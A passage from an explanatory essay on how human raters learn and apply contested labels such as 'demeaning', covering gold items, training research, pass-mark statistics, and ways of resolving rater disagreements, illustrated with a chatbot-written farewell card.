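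In a worked example from the same manual, someone newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes who has no insurance asks how to pay for insulin. The chatbot mostly offers comfort and adds that "there are programs out there". The correct score for advancing the user's goal is 1 out of 3, because the reply doesn't name any programs or explain how to find one, but a rater might count it as partial help and give it a 2. A rater who studies the example learns to ask what the person could do after reading the reply, which is more useful than learning the score for this one case.

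Raters seem able to learn this from written materials. Ariel and Laban recruited two outsiders online and gave them scoring descriptions, worked examples and a comprehension check. On 191 responses, the outsiders' average scores agreed with the authors' scores at kappas between 0.82 and 0.90, using a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. That is impressive, but the worked examples are themselves a form of training, and the study had no group that went without them.

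Bernts and Hak (1993) found that raters also learn practical rules that are independent of the instructions. They studied five excerpts from transcripts of conversations between a researcher and two raters who were learning to classify answers to open-ended survey questions. They suggest that part of the raters' agreement came from these rules, whereas the usual explanation for the success of such training is that it conveys the theory behind the labels.

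For example, a survey might ask people what it means to be healthy. Raters label each answer "absence of illness" or "fitness", using instructions that explain the theory behind each label. Someone answers, "Not needing the doctor, and being able to run for a bus." One rater chooses "absence of illness" and the other chooses "fitness". The trainer says, "When they mention both, we take whichever comes first." After that, the two raters agree on such answers without having learned anything about health.

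### Agreement as an artefact of training

Bernts and Hak worry that the apparent success of training may be an artefact, meaning that the training itself produces the agreement. Two raters who have both learned to take whatever comes first would separately label an answer "fitness" even if the label poorly described what the person meant. People usually take agreement between raters as evidence about the items, but here it could come from the shared training.

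Suppose the survey has 100 answers. Of these, 70 mention only one theme (35 illness and 35 fitness), and the raters agree on all of them. The other 30 mention both themes, and the raters agree on just 15, so their overall agreement is 85%. The trainer's rule, "take whichever comes first", then raises agreement to 100%, and so would the opposite rule, "take whichever comes last".

| | Take the first theme | Take the last theme |
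|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the raters | 100% | 100% |
| Answers labeled "absence of illness" | 59 | 41 |
| Answers labeled "fitness" | 41 | 59 |

These totals assume that illness comes first in 24 of the 30 mixed answers. Under one rule, the researcher reports that most people think of health as the absence of illness, and under the other, as fitness. Kappa is 1 in both cases, and a reader who has only the published instructions wouldn't know there had been a choice of rule.

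Conventions like these are common and often harmless if the team publishes them. Ariel and Laban tell raters who hesitate between two neighbouring scores to choose the lower one. This lowers some scores and probably increases agreement, but anyone who reads the manual can take that into account. The informal notes from the voice-agent study are more worrying because an outsider cannot check which conventions the three raters adopted.

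However, agreement among raters is not artificial merely because it depends on rules that go beyond the instructions. Instructions never fully specify how to apply them, so by that standard all agreement among trained raters would be artificial. A supporter of the initiation account would add that people learn most words from others who correct them, and nobody concludes that their later agreement about what is rude or kind is artificial.

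It seems better to ask whether a rule relates to what the label means. The rule that praise is demeaning when it depends on low expectations gives a reason why Dana's card might insult mothers, and Tom can dispute that reason. The rule "Take whichever comes first" doesn't explain why an answer is about illness.

The evidence from the transcripts is also narrow. Five excerpts involving two raters can show that trainers sometimes pass on unwritten rules, but not how common this is or what share of a typical gain in kappa it explains. A trainer who can state a rule aloud can usually type it into the guideline, so the absence of these rules from the text doesn't prove that text could not have conveyed them.

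### Garfinkel's clinic records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had met a harder version of the problem in the 1960s. He wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic at UCLA selected applicants for treatment (*Studies in Ethnomethodology*, 1967). Two graduate students transferred information from the clinic's case folders to a standard coding sheet. Garfinkel planned an ordinary check of whether they agreed, then became more interested in how they arrived at their answers.

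Even when a folder seemed clear, the students were relying on what they knew, or assumed, about how the clinic worked. Suppose a folder contains no record of an intake interview but shows that treatment had begun. A student who believes that the clinic never treats anyone without an interview will record that one took place. Both students may reason this way and agree. But the study was meant to find out how the clinic dealt with applicants, and the students were using their beliefs about that to produce the data.

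Garfinkel called the considerations the students relied on "ad hoc". The students let small misfits pass, read an unspoken "unless" into an instruction, or treated a list of examples as if it ended in "et cetera". He did not think better instructions would end this, because the students needed such considerations to match any instruction to any folder. He compared people who complain about these considerations to someone who wants a building's walls removed to see what holds up the roof.

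Unlike the rule about taking the first theme, much of this knowledge did not depend on a trainer. Raters of demeaning text have similar knowledge. When Ines asks whether anyone would write Dana's sentence about a father, she draws on years of hearing how people talk about mothers and fathers at work. A calibration meeting may teach Tom a new rule, or it may only remind him of something he already knows. If it only reminds him, the meeting would work well with raters who share that background and badly with raters who do not, even if both groups heard the same discussion.

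Bernts and Hak urge researchers to control coder training more strictly. If Garfinkel is right, no amount of control will produce raters who use only the written instructions. But a team can record its meetings, write down each rule that changes a label, and ask people outside the project whether the rule follows from the definition. An outsider might well accept the rule about low expectations, because it explains what could be wrong with Dana's card. An outsider would reject "When in doubt, go with Ines," even though that rule would produce at least as much agreement.

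## What do gold examples teach that a definition does not?

Once a team has ruled that Dana's card is demeaning, the card becomes a gold item, which the team can show to every new rater with the label attached. Teams use gold items to teach raters, decide whom to admit, and check the work of those they admit.

### Teaching, admitting and checking

A teaching example shows the rater an item, its label and ideally the reason for that label. On an entry test, raters choose a label before they see the correct one. In a hidden check, the gold item is mixed into the ordinary queue, and raters don't know it already has a correct label.

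Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, used gold items in all these ways. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. The instructions gave examples with reasons. Newcomers then had to pass a test of 20 items with known answers before they could earn anything, and 116 of the 149 people who took it passed. After that, workers saw five more items with known answers for every 20 ordinary ones, and anyone who got one wrong was shown the correct answer and an explanation. Workers with poor scores received a warning and then lost access to the task.

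Other teams never show raters the gold answers. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system for three raters who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Each batch of 30 recordings contains 3 gold ones, and the raters can't tell which. They learn instead from the other 27, because a reviewer who finds a fault in the work sends it back with comments, and the rater has to correct it.

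Once a rater has received feedback on a gold item, the item is less useful as a test because the rater may remember the answer. Le and colleagues warn that returning workers can learn the gold items this way. A team that wants to both teach and test raters needs a separate set of items for each purpose.

### Who decides the right answer?

In the shopping study, experts at the retailer set the gold labels. On the health hotline, doctors, administrators and the most senior rater set them. Khan prefers gold labels to measuring agreement, which can't expose a mistake that all three raters make. That is a good argument when someone can replay the recording, because a rater can then prove that a doctor wrote "malaria" where the caller said "measles".

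Nobody can check a recording to find out whether Dana's card is demeaning. The person who sets the gold label may have studied insults, may belong to the group in question, or may just run the project. A careful team will ask several such people to label the card separately and then settle their differences, but the label still rests on agreement between raters, even if they are more senior. Two expert teams can also disagree. FairPrism's team and its critics would give opposite gold labels to the text that compares women to Ferraris.

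### Johnny and the waterfowl

Even if everyone accepts the gold labels, it isn't obvious why raters need them as well as a definition. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described a similar puzzle in physics teaching, where students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but couldn't solve the problems at the end. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn (1974) says students overcome this difficulty when they see that a new problem is like one they have already met. He calls a field's standard solved problems its exemplars.

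Kuhn explains how exemplars work with a story about a boy, Johnny, who can already recognize birds. At the zoo, his father points out a swan. Johnny soon calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After a few more attempts and corrections, Johnny can tell swans, geese and ducks apart as well as his father can, though he may be unable to say what a swan is. Kuhn argues that the corrections have changed what Johnny notices, so that he now pays more attention to the length and curve of the neck and less to the differences between one swan and another.

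Kuhn accepts that someone could watch Johnny and write down a rule that fits all his answers, but several rules would fit, as with Wittgenstein's number series. In his parallel from physics, scientists may define electrical resistance as voltage divided by current, or as whatever a certain instrument measures. The two definitions give the same results until someone tries a much higher voltage and finds that the ratio has changed. Under the first definition the resistance has changed, while under the second Ohm's law has failed.

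Like the physics student, a rater such as Tom may agree with every word of the definition of "demeaning" and still not connect it with a cheerful farewell card. If he has seen "He's very articulate for an immigrant" labeled "demeaning", he may recognize the same backhanded praise in the sentence about Dana. He already knew from the definition that disrespect matters, and he learns from the example one form it takes.

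The story of Johnny fits the habit account as well as it fits the initiation account, although Patton's *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice* treats initiation into a research tradition as central to Kuhn's view of scientific training. Johnny's father only points, approves and corrects, and the change takes place in one child's perception. Nothing in the story requires father and son to share more than matching habits.

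### Three examples and two boundaries

Johnny's task is also easier than a rater's. Swans and geese form separate clusters with nothing in between, so it hardly matters where he would draw the line. Kuhn says that if Johnny had met a series of birds that bridged the gap, he would have had to divide them by definition. Raters do face such a series, since texts range from harmless to demeaning without a gap.

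Suppose Tom has come to think that text is demeaning if it treats a group as less able than other people. Ines thinks it is demeaning if it treats a group as worse in any respect, including character. Both study these gold items:

| Gold item | Gold label | Tom's boundary | Ines's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners can't understand a contract." | Demeaning | Demeaning | Demeaning |
| "He's very articulate for an immigrant." | Demeaning | Demeaning | Demeaning |
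| "Half of our nurses are immigrants." | Not demeaning | Not demeaning | Not demeaning |
| "Lock the stockroom when the immigrants are on shift." | Demeaning | Not demeaning | Demeaning |

The first three items fit both boundaries, so Tom and Ines could each get full marks and never discover that they disagree. They would label the fourth differently because it accuses immigrants of stealing but doesn't mention their ability.

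From the label alone, Tom learns that he was wrong about the stockroom, but he has to guess why. He might decide that honesty counts as well as ability, or that any instruction about immigrants is demeaning. A short reason, such as "It presents a group as dishonest", rules out the second guess, and that reason is a small piece of definition. Raters therefore need both examples and definitions for contested labels, because an example shows what the words apply to and the words identify which feature of the example mattered.

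Raters can learn more from a few well-chosen gold items than from many random ones. To choose them, the team has to work out which labels its raters might confuse and find items near the boundary between those labels.

### What a pass mark can detect

An entry test often has a simple rule, such as at least 18 correct answers out of 20. Suppose a rater's true accuracy, meaning the share of all such items that he would label as the gold does, is $p$. If the items are equally hard and his answers are independent, his chance of passing is:

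$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=18}^{20} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

Suppose a test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 18. A rater with a true accuracy of 80%, clearly below the pass mark, has a 13.7% chance of exactly 18 correct answers, a 5.8% chance of 19 and a 1.2% chance of 20, so he passes about 21% of the time. A rater with a true accuracy of 90%, exactly at the pass mark, passes only about 68% of the time.

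Retakes make this worse. If the weaker rater may try three times with fresh items, his chance of getting in rises to about 50%. A longer test separates the two groups much better. With 100 items and a pass mark of 86, about 93% of the better raters pass and only 8% of the weaker ones. Hidden checks can build up a sample of that size, but Khan's raters do at most two batches a day, with six gold recordings in total, so reaching 100 would take at least 17 working days.

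The pass mark is also a choice. Khan describes the hotline's pass marks, 85% for transcripts and 90% for the other tasks, as educated guesses.

A rater who is wrong about only one kind of item can also pass the test. Suppose that 5% of items resemble the remark about the stockroom, and that Tom gets all of them wrong and everything else right. A random test of 20 items contains none of them 36% of the time. The test allows two mistakes, so he passes about 92% of the time. His overall accuracy is 95%, but he will mislabel every accusation of dishonesty in the queue. If the team cares about such items, it should put several in the test and score them separately.

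### Raters also learn how common a label is

Raters can't learn from a definition of "demeaning" how often they will meet demeaning text. Gold items give them an impression of this, whether or not the team intends it. Le and colleagues tested the effect by running the same shopping task with five different mixes of gold items.

The most important label was "Not Matching", for a product related to the search but not what the shopper wanted, such as a phone case for the search "iphone". It was the correct label for 82.7% of the items Le and colleagues used to measure performance.

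| "Not Matching" share of gold items | Average accuracy of individual workers | Share of true "Not Matching" items they found | Share of their "Not Matching" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 90.9% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% | 91.7% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 91.5% |

Workers who had seen "Not Matching" more often in the gold items later found more of the non-matching items. Their accuracy also rose, but accuracy is a poor measure here because answering "Not Matching" for every product would have scored 82.7%, higher than the average worker in every group.

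Le and colleagues recommend dividing gold items evenly between labels. Workers whose gold items were split almost equally between "Matching" and "Not Matching" gave the most reliable "Not Matching" labels. Their majority vote was also the most accurate, at 87.7% correct, compared with 85% for the group whose gold items resembled the real distribution.

These differences are small, and the study has no significance tests. Between 17 and 37 workers passed the entry test in each group. The mixes also differed in their share of "Off Topic" items, which made up 19% of the gold in the first group and 3% in the last. The steady rise in "Not Matching" items that workers found is more convincing than the case for any particular mix.

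Suppose a team is labeling demeaning text, and 5% of its queue is demeaning. If the gold items match that rate, a rater who always answers "not demeaning" will average 19 out of 20 on the entry test. If half the gold items are demeaning, raters get more practice at the distinction but may expect demeaning text too often. The team could use the even mix and tell raters that demeaning text will be much rarer in the queue.

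### Practice against expert scores

Psychologists who study how managers rate employees have researched this kind of teaching the longest. In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on sample performances and compare their scores with target scores set by experts, so that they learn to judge by the same standards.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical training session from four experiments with 471 students. A trainer read out definitions of five qualities, such as leadership and decisiveness, and discussed behavior that would earn high or low scores. The students rated a practice video, discussed their ratings, and heard why the person in the video deserved each target score. This took about 45 minutes. A comparison group heard the same definitions, then watched a general film about assessing performance. The comparison comes close to testing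 what examples add to a definition, since both groups had the definitions but only one had worked cases.

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier experiments on frame-of-reference training and three other methods, including training that warns raters about common errors. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate.

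The size of the improvement depends on how accuracy is measured. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the target scores across the people rated. If experts give three employees 2, 3 and 5, a rater who gives them 1, 2 and 4 has a perfect correlation even though every score is too low. That may be good enough for ranking employees, but not for deciding whether a text is "somewhat" or "very" demeaning.

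Worked cases may also explain only part of the improvement from training. *Rater training*, an article in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, argues that earlier experiments had weak control groups, which made improvement too easy to show. It reports an experiment that separated the parts of the training. Repeated practice made raters more accurate, and feedback on their practice ratings increased the effect. Explaining the standards made raters agree more with one another, but they came no closer to the target scores than a control group did.

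In all this research, accuracy means closeness to the experts' scores. Gorman and colleagues, for example, used target scores that three graduate students with assessment experience had agreed on after rating the videos separately. Training people in the experts' standards and then scoring them by those standards is a fair test of whether the standards can be taught, but the experts' judgment needs a separate defense.

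### When trained raters reject the gold

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) reports a case in which trained raters largely agreed with each other but hardly at all with the gold labels. The raters compared pairs of Chinese government directives and decided whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier policy, or was irrelevant because it concerned a different policy. These labels aren't value-laden, but "irrelevant" has a disputed boundary, as "demeaning" does.

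The boundary between related and irrelevant pairs moved during the project. The first gold labels followed a loose instruction to mark a pair irrelevant only if the subjects were clearly different. The final guideline required both directives in a related pair to concern the same programme, regime or initiative. A rater following the loose instruction could easily have called Jilin City's 1993 gas rules and Benxi City's 2013 gas rules related. They are irrelevant under the final guideline because each city regulates its own supply.

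Chang and colleagues gave two new raters a guide to the strict rule and 90 training pairs. Each pair came with two earlier raters' labels, the gold label and a written rationale. The new raters then labeled 30 further pairs without seeing any answers. The plan was to test them before and after training, but the paper gives only the later scores, so the training's effect is unknown. Converted from percentages into pairs, the results were:

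| Comparison | Same label out of five | Kappa | Same answer on related or irrelevant | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two raters with each other | 20 of 30 | 0.519 | 25 of 30 | 0.667 |
| Rater C with the gold | 5 of 30 | 0.038 | 15 of 30 | 0.000 |
| Rater D with the gold | 4 of 30 | 0.008 | 16 of 30 | 0.000 |

The two kappas of zero mean very little, because every gold label in the test was "related", and kappa is always zero when one side uses a single label. The counts are more useful, as they show that rater C rejected 15 of these pairs and rater D rejected 14. Chang and colleagues chose disputed cases for over half the test, and they attribute the low agreement with the gold labels to the change of rule.

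The stricter rule about relevance explains only part of the disagreement with the gold. Among the pairs they called related, rater C chose the same kind of change as the gold in only 5 of 15, and rater D in 4 of 16. The kinds of change may be hard to tell apart, since two earlier raters using the final guideline agreed on only 7 of the 20 pairs that both had labeled as continuing, expanding or restricting a policy.

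Some of the gold labels were wrong. A later audit looked for directives from different jurisdictions and changed 60 of the 1,000 gold labels to "irrelevant". Three of the 60 were in the blind test, and both new raters had already called all three irrelevant. But the figures imply that the two raters had jointly rejected 12 pairs, so the audit confirmed their judgment on only a quarter of these. Their agreement doesn't prove that they were right about the rest, because both had learned from the same guide and the same rationales. The level of agreement is also uncertain, since with 30 pairs a kappa of 0.519 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.24.

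A gold label records what somebody decided under one version of a guideline. After the guideline changes, a rater may score badly because she is careless or because she is following the new rule, and the team can't tell which from the score alone. An entry test with a 90% pass mark would have excluded both kinds of rater. To prevent this, a team can note which version each gold label follows and relabel gold items after every revision. Khan's team can correct its gold answers, but it freezes a copy when a recording enters a batch so that past scores don't change.

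Suppose a team had made Dana's card a gold item, labeled "not at all demeaning", before ruling on backhanded praise. If nobody updated the label, Ines would lose a point for following the ruling, and Tom would gain one for ignoring it.

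## How are disputed items decided?

A team needs a single label for Dana's card before it can make the card a gold item. In the practice batch, Tom, Joan and Marta scored the card 0 for "not at all demeaning", Kofi scored it 1 for "somewhat" and Ines scored it 2 for "very". If the team hasn't yet ruled on backhanded praise, it could take a vote, ask a senior rater, have the five raters talk until they agree, or send the card to a panel.

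### Four ways to decide Dana's card

A majority vote gives the card a 0, since three of the five raters chose that score. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, AI researchers usually collect three to five ratings per item and let the majority decide. Voting makes sense if raters are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. If each of three raters is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability:

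$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if only 40% of raters can spot an insult inside a compliment, the majority vote on such items is right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than picking one rater at random.

The result also depends on who votes. Seven of the ten possible trios from these five raters would give the card a 0. The other three trios contain Ines, Kofi and one colleague, whose scores all differ, so there is no majority. *OATS* (2023), a dataset of opinions in reviews, brought in an expert for such cases. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Three agreed closely with one another, while the other two agreed less well with the rest. Agreement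 was substantial in the batches that the first three labeled and only fair in batches that one of the other two helped label, although the topics were the same. If all five had voted on every item, the three who agreed closely would have won most of the disputes, whether or not they were right.

Asking a senior rater to decide assumes that they know more than the other raters, which is plausible in medicine. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two raters about patients' records. The haematologist saw both answers side by side, with the evidence and comments, and also recorded whether the dispute would have affected a clinical decision. If the haematologist couldn't answer a question either, the team dropped it, so the dataset probably lost some of the hardest questions. Expertise in disrespect is harder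 to verify than expertise in blood disease. A senior rater who has studied workplace insults might give Dana's card a 2, because "for a mother of three" relies on a view of mothers in general, but another senior rater might give it a 0.

Discussion to consensus assumes that raters will agree once they hear one another's reasons. Ariel and Laban have their raters reread notes on what a good reply must contain, then exchange scores and written justifications. The raters may agree on either original score or a third, and they record why. Ines might persuade her colleagues that the praise assumes mothers fall behind, while Tom persuades them that it concerns one person. They would then choose 1, which the FairPrism guideline assigns to demeaning text about an individual. But five tired raters could also choose 1 because it is halfway between 0 and 2, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference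 without a written reason.

Using a panel assumes that several informed people should weigh the case together. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known version, the Delphi method. Experts give and justify their estimates anonymously, a facilitator summarizes the answers, and the experts reconsider over several rounds without dealing with one another directly. A panel of three outsiders might still disagree about Dana's card and return it as unresolved.

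| Procedure | Assumption about the dispute | Possible result for Dana's card |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Most raters are right and err independently | 0 |
| Senior rater | One person knows more than the others | 2 |
| Discussion to consensus | Raters will agree once they hear each other's reasons | 1 |
| Panel | Several informed people should weigh the case, and may find no single answer | Unresolved |

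A vote is the only procedure that decides the label from the raters' scores alone. A team that chooses its procedure after seeing the item can use that choice to determine the label, so it should settle the procedure in advance.

Teams can also combine procedures. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three raters scored how demanding each test question was. They discussed a question when their scores differed by two or more points, and settled smaller gaps by majority vote. Voting on the smaller gaps saves time, but a one-point gap can still be important. On FairPrism's scale, raters who choose 0 and 1 disagree about whether the text is demeaning at all.

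### Finding the source of a dispute

A team can choose a procedure more easily if it knows why its raters disagree. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, list five sources of disagreement: an unclear task or guideline, unequal background knowledge, inconsistent labeling by one rater, conflicting interpretations of a text, and simple mistakes. For a label such as "demeaning", a team can sort disagreements into four categories: slips, missing information, ambiguous guidelines, and differences in values.

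A slip is a label that the rater would withdraw on a second look. Kofi may have pressed the wrong key, or may have scored a nearly identical sentence differently an hour earlier. The team can point this out to him, but he may give way to be agreeable, so it is safer to show him the card again some weeks later without his old answer. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends comparing raters' labels with their own earlier labels as well as with other raters' labels. Researchers in language processing very rarely report the first comparison. If Kofi's score changes each time, much of his disagreement is noise, but if Ines gives the card a 2 every time, the 2 is her real opinion.

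Raters may also disagree because they assume different facts. Tom thinks the chatbot that wrote the card would have said the same of a father, and Ines doubts it. The team can ask the chatbot for several cards for fathers of three and show both raters the results. If the chatbot praises fathers in the same words and Ines lowers her score to 0, the raters had disagreed about what the chatbot would write rather than about what counts as disrespect.

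The team can test whether the guideline is ambiguous by writing down both readings and asking Tom and Ines to label the card under each. Under one reading, text might count as demeaning only if it expresses contempt, while under the other, low expectations might be enough. If both raters answer 0 under the first reading and 2 under the second, they agree about the card, and someone needs to choose which reading to use.

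Tom and Ines may know the same facts, understand both readings and still disagree about which is right. Tom thinks a kind remark that pleases Dana does no wrong, and Ines thinks it wrongs other mothers even if Dana enjoys it. They disagree about values, so more information about the card probably won't settle it.

The team can still turn such a dispute into a question about the guideline by telling raters which standard to use. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend this for datasets meant to supply correct answers. They want the task to specify a perspective and the raters to reach full agreement. They advise against letting a "dictator" settle persistent disputes, whether by personal decision or by applying a rule such as majority vote, because this hides defects in the task. But someone also has to choose the perspective, and raters who reject it are still overruled, although they can at least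 read the rule.

Oortwijn and colleagues observed two teams using their procedure. One team scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for evidence of his views on the theory of knowledge. Its kappa was about 0.65 before the raters discussed their disputes and 1 afterwards. Some disputes were about paragraphs where Quine was only reporting other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that such paragraphs don't count as evidence. Others involved the term "first philosophy", which the raters understood differently. The team agreed on a description of the term and relabeled the paragraphs containing it.

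The other team checked whether articles on the history of philosophy explained their choice of sources and made wide historical claims. Its initial kappa was about 0.71. The team attributed 62% of its disagreements to inconsistent labeling, 21% to an unclear task or guideline, 10% to unequal expertise and 7% to simple mistakes. By this count, more than two thirds were slips, either inconsistent labeling or simple mistakes. However, the raters diagnosed their own disputes, and some may have found it easier to admit to inconsistency than to defend an unpopular reading. Neither task used value-laden labels, so the figures don't measure how often people disagree about values.

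Kappa was only about 0.45 on the two questions about wide claims, because the raters hadn't agreed on what counted as a wide claim. They resolved these disputes case by case, but Oortwijn and colleagues warn that refining a definition can also change the labels of items on which the raters already agreed, so the team would have to recheck those too.

### Which disputes end in agreement?

Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether discussion ends disputes. Some of their 316 online workers judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, and others judged whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Only the place task came with official definitions.

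The workers first labeled items alone. The system then put them in groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed item. They argued by text message in two rounds. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Schaekermann and colleagues counted a dispute as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. They analyzed 308 groups, about a third of which had shrunk to two people who disagreed.

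Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. The estimates imply that the odds of agreement were about one-ninth as high when everyone in a group blamed personal taste as when nobody did. But the workers gave these explanations after their discussions, so failing to agree may have led them to call the case subjective.

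Discussion may also change what workers see as the cause of a disagreement. In the place task, 49% expected missing context to cause disagreement, but only 24% named it after discussion. Disputes about sarcasm were not statistically significantly harder to resolve than disputes about places, so a team shouldn't assume that a dispute can't be resolved because the label sounds subjective.

### Eighty decisions about an AI agent

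*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an adjudication in unusual detail. Im and a colleague from the same company each read 120 conversations in which an AI agent served customers of an airline or a shop. For each conversation, they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed company policy, and whether it had changed the customer's records only when it should have.

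The two raters disagreed most about policy. At first they gave the same answer on 78 of the 120 conversations (0.650). As planned in advance, they held one meeting and adopted a clearer rule, under which an agent complies if the final outcome complies, even if the agent corrected a mistake along the way. Both then judged policy again independently, and they agreed on 89 conversations (0.742).

| Policy compliance | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
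|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.650 | 0.742 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

After the meeting, both raters answered "compliant" more often. Chance agreement, which kappa subtracts, therefore rose from about 0.49 to about 0.63, and kappa didn't rise. Disputes fell from 42 to 31, but a more lenient rule could have caused that even if the raters had become no better at recognizing violations. The raters didn't repeat the exercise to reach a target, although another round might well have produced a better figure.

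The raters still disagreed on at least one question in 62 conversations, which left 80 decisions to make. The published rates imply that 19 concerned the handling of the request, 31 concerned policy and 30 concerned changes to records. The two raters met, reviewed the evidence again and wrote a justification for each final label. They also kept a record of their original labels.

Agreement should be calculated from those original labels, because the final labels contain no disagreements and would always give a perfect score. The original labels also show whose answer won each dispute. If Im, who designed the study, had won 70 of the 80 decisions, readers would want to know whether that was because of the evidence or Im's position.

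Later researchers can also use the original labels to test the study's conclusions. For example, Im reports that none of four automatic evaluators matched the final policy labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant". Researchers could check whether this also holds for the 89 conversations on which the raters agreed.

Even a simple count of how often adjudication changes a label is useful. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that repair software with a visual interface, two reviewers labeled 32 recordings. Adjudication covered 110 entries on which they differed and changed the primary reviewer's label in only 17. The primary reviewer may have been more careful, or the adjudication may have favored the label already in place. Most evaluation studies don't give readers enough information to raise this question. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*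 cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long AI-written texts, in which fewer than a third explained how they had resolved disagreements.

### What raters learn from a decision

If the team settles Dana's card by a silent vote, its raters learn nothing from the decision. If a senior rater changes Tom's 0 to a 2 and sends back only the number, Tom has to guess the reason, as he did with the gold item about the stockroom. If he had taken part in a discussion of the card, he would know why Ines objected and how the others answered his argument that mothers of three are simply busy.

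Schaekermann and colleagues found some evidence that the discussion itself helps. They had 24 additional workers reconsider their answers without new information, and another 26 reconsider after seeing who had disagreed with them. Only the workers who discussed their disputes became significantly more accurate, and they also scored significantly higher than both other groups. These comparisons used only 25 sentences from the place task, for which correct answers were available. The workers had already labeled these sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that they could apply what they learned to new ones.

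Senior people can decide disputed items and still explain their reasons to raters. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), raters marked contradictions between peer reviews of scientific papers. Experts first settled their own disagreements, then went through the practice labels with the raters and pointed out systematic errors. During the main work, the experts decided the disputed cases. The raters' average kappa on the strength of a contradiction was 0.64, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the joint review contributed.

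### Rank and confidence

Raters sometimes change their answers because of social pressure rather than a better argument. A September 2025 Guardian report by Varsha Bansal covered people who rate Google's AI products for a contractor, GlobalLogic. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal quotes, reproduced it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025). Two raters who disagreed held a consensus meeting, but one worker said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli commented that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation may sway a group.

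This account comes from one anonymous worker and can't establish how common such bullying is. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google said that the ratings are one of many measures and don't directly affect its models. But if a rater were bullied into agreeing, the record would look the same as if the agreement were sincere, since both end with two matching labels.

Deadlines may make this worse. Another worker told Bansal that the time limit per task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Kiesler and Sproull, who found that people under time limits exchanged fewer arguments and became more polarized. They also cite Nemeth's finding that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict changed their minds more often and felt more confident in the result. So a team can't treat raters' confidence after a meeting as evidence that they chose the right label.

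In their experiment, Schaekermann and colleagues had workers use pseudonyms and type their arguments, so that nobody could win by rank or tone of voice. Workers cast their final votes privately and could answer "irresolvable". When a group began split two to one, about half the discussions ended with everyone adopting the majority's label. In the rest, the group either stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's label.

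Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their design discouraged people from blindly following the majority. That may be right, but they had no comparison groups that argued without the safeguards. Their test also combined groups that stayed divided with groups the dissenter persuaded, so it doesn't show how often a lone dissenter changed the others' minds.

They also found that groups in which one person did most of the writing were more likely to agree and, on the sentences with known answers, more likely to agree on the correct label. Someone who has spotted the decisive phrase has more to say. On a question of values, however, the person who says the most may only be more stubborn, and there is no answer key to check against.

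Some of these safeguards are difficult to use in a small team. Colleagues who have heard Ines discuss backhanded praise for a month will recognize her even if she uses a pseudonym. Private final votes and an option to leave a dispute open are easier to arrange, but raters may not leave disputes open even when they can. Im's two raters had that option in all 80 decisions and never used it.

The team can also prevent direct pressure by not letting raters talk to each other. For *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), software highlighted every difference between two raters' labels. Each rater could correct their own label, reject the other's, or consult a supervisor, but the two couldn't talk to each other. Their agreement on sentiment, measured with a form of kappa, rose from 0.31 to 0.62. Some of the gain may have come from copying, since each rater could see the other's answers. A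 supervisor can also impose a view.

If the team has kept the original labels, it can check afterwards whether pressure influenced the decisions. Suppose Tom and Ines disagreed on 40 items and Ines's label became final on 34 of them. The team can give all 40 to an experienced outsider who sees both labels but not who gave them or which became final. If the outsider prefers Ines's label on about 34, her labels were probably chosen on their merits. If the outsider prefers hers on only 20, the team should look more closely at how its meetings work.

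## How do hard cases change the guideline?

Once the team has decided how to label Dana's card, the decision helps with later items only if the other raters hear of it and someone writes it down. It also casts doubt on earlier labels, since raters may already have marked dozens of backhanded compliments the other way.

### From a question to an entry

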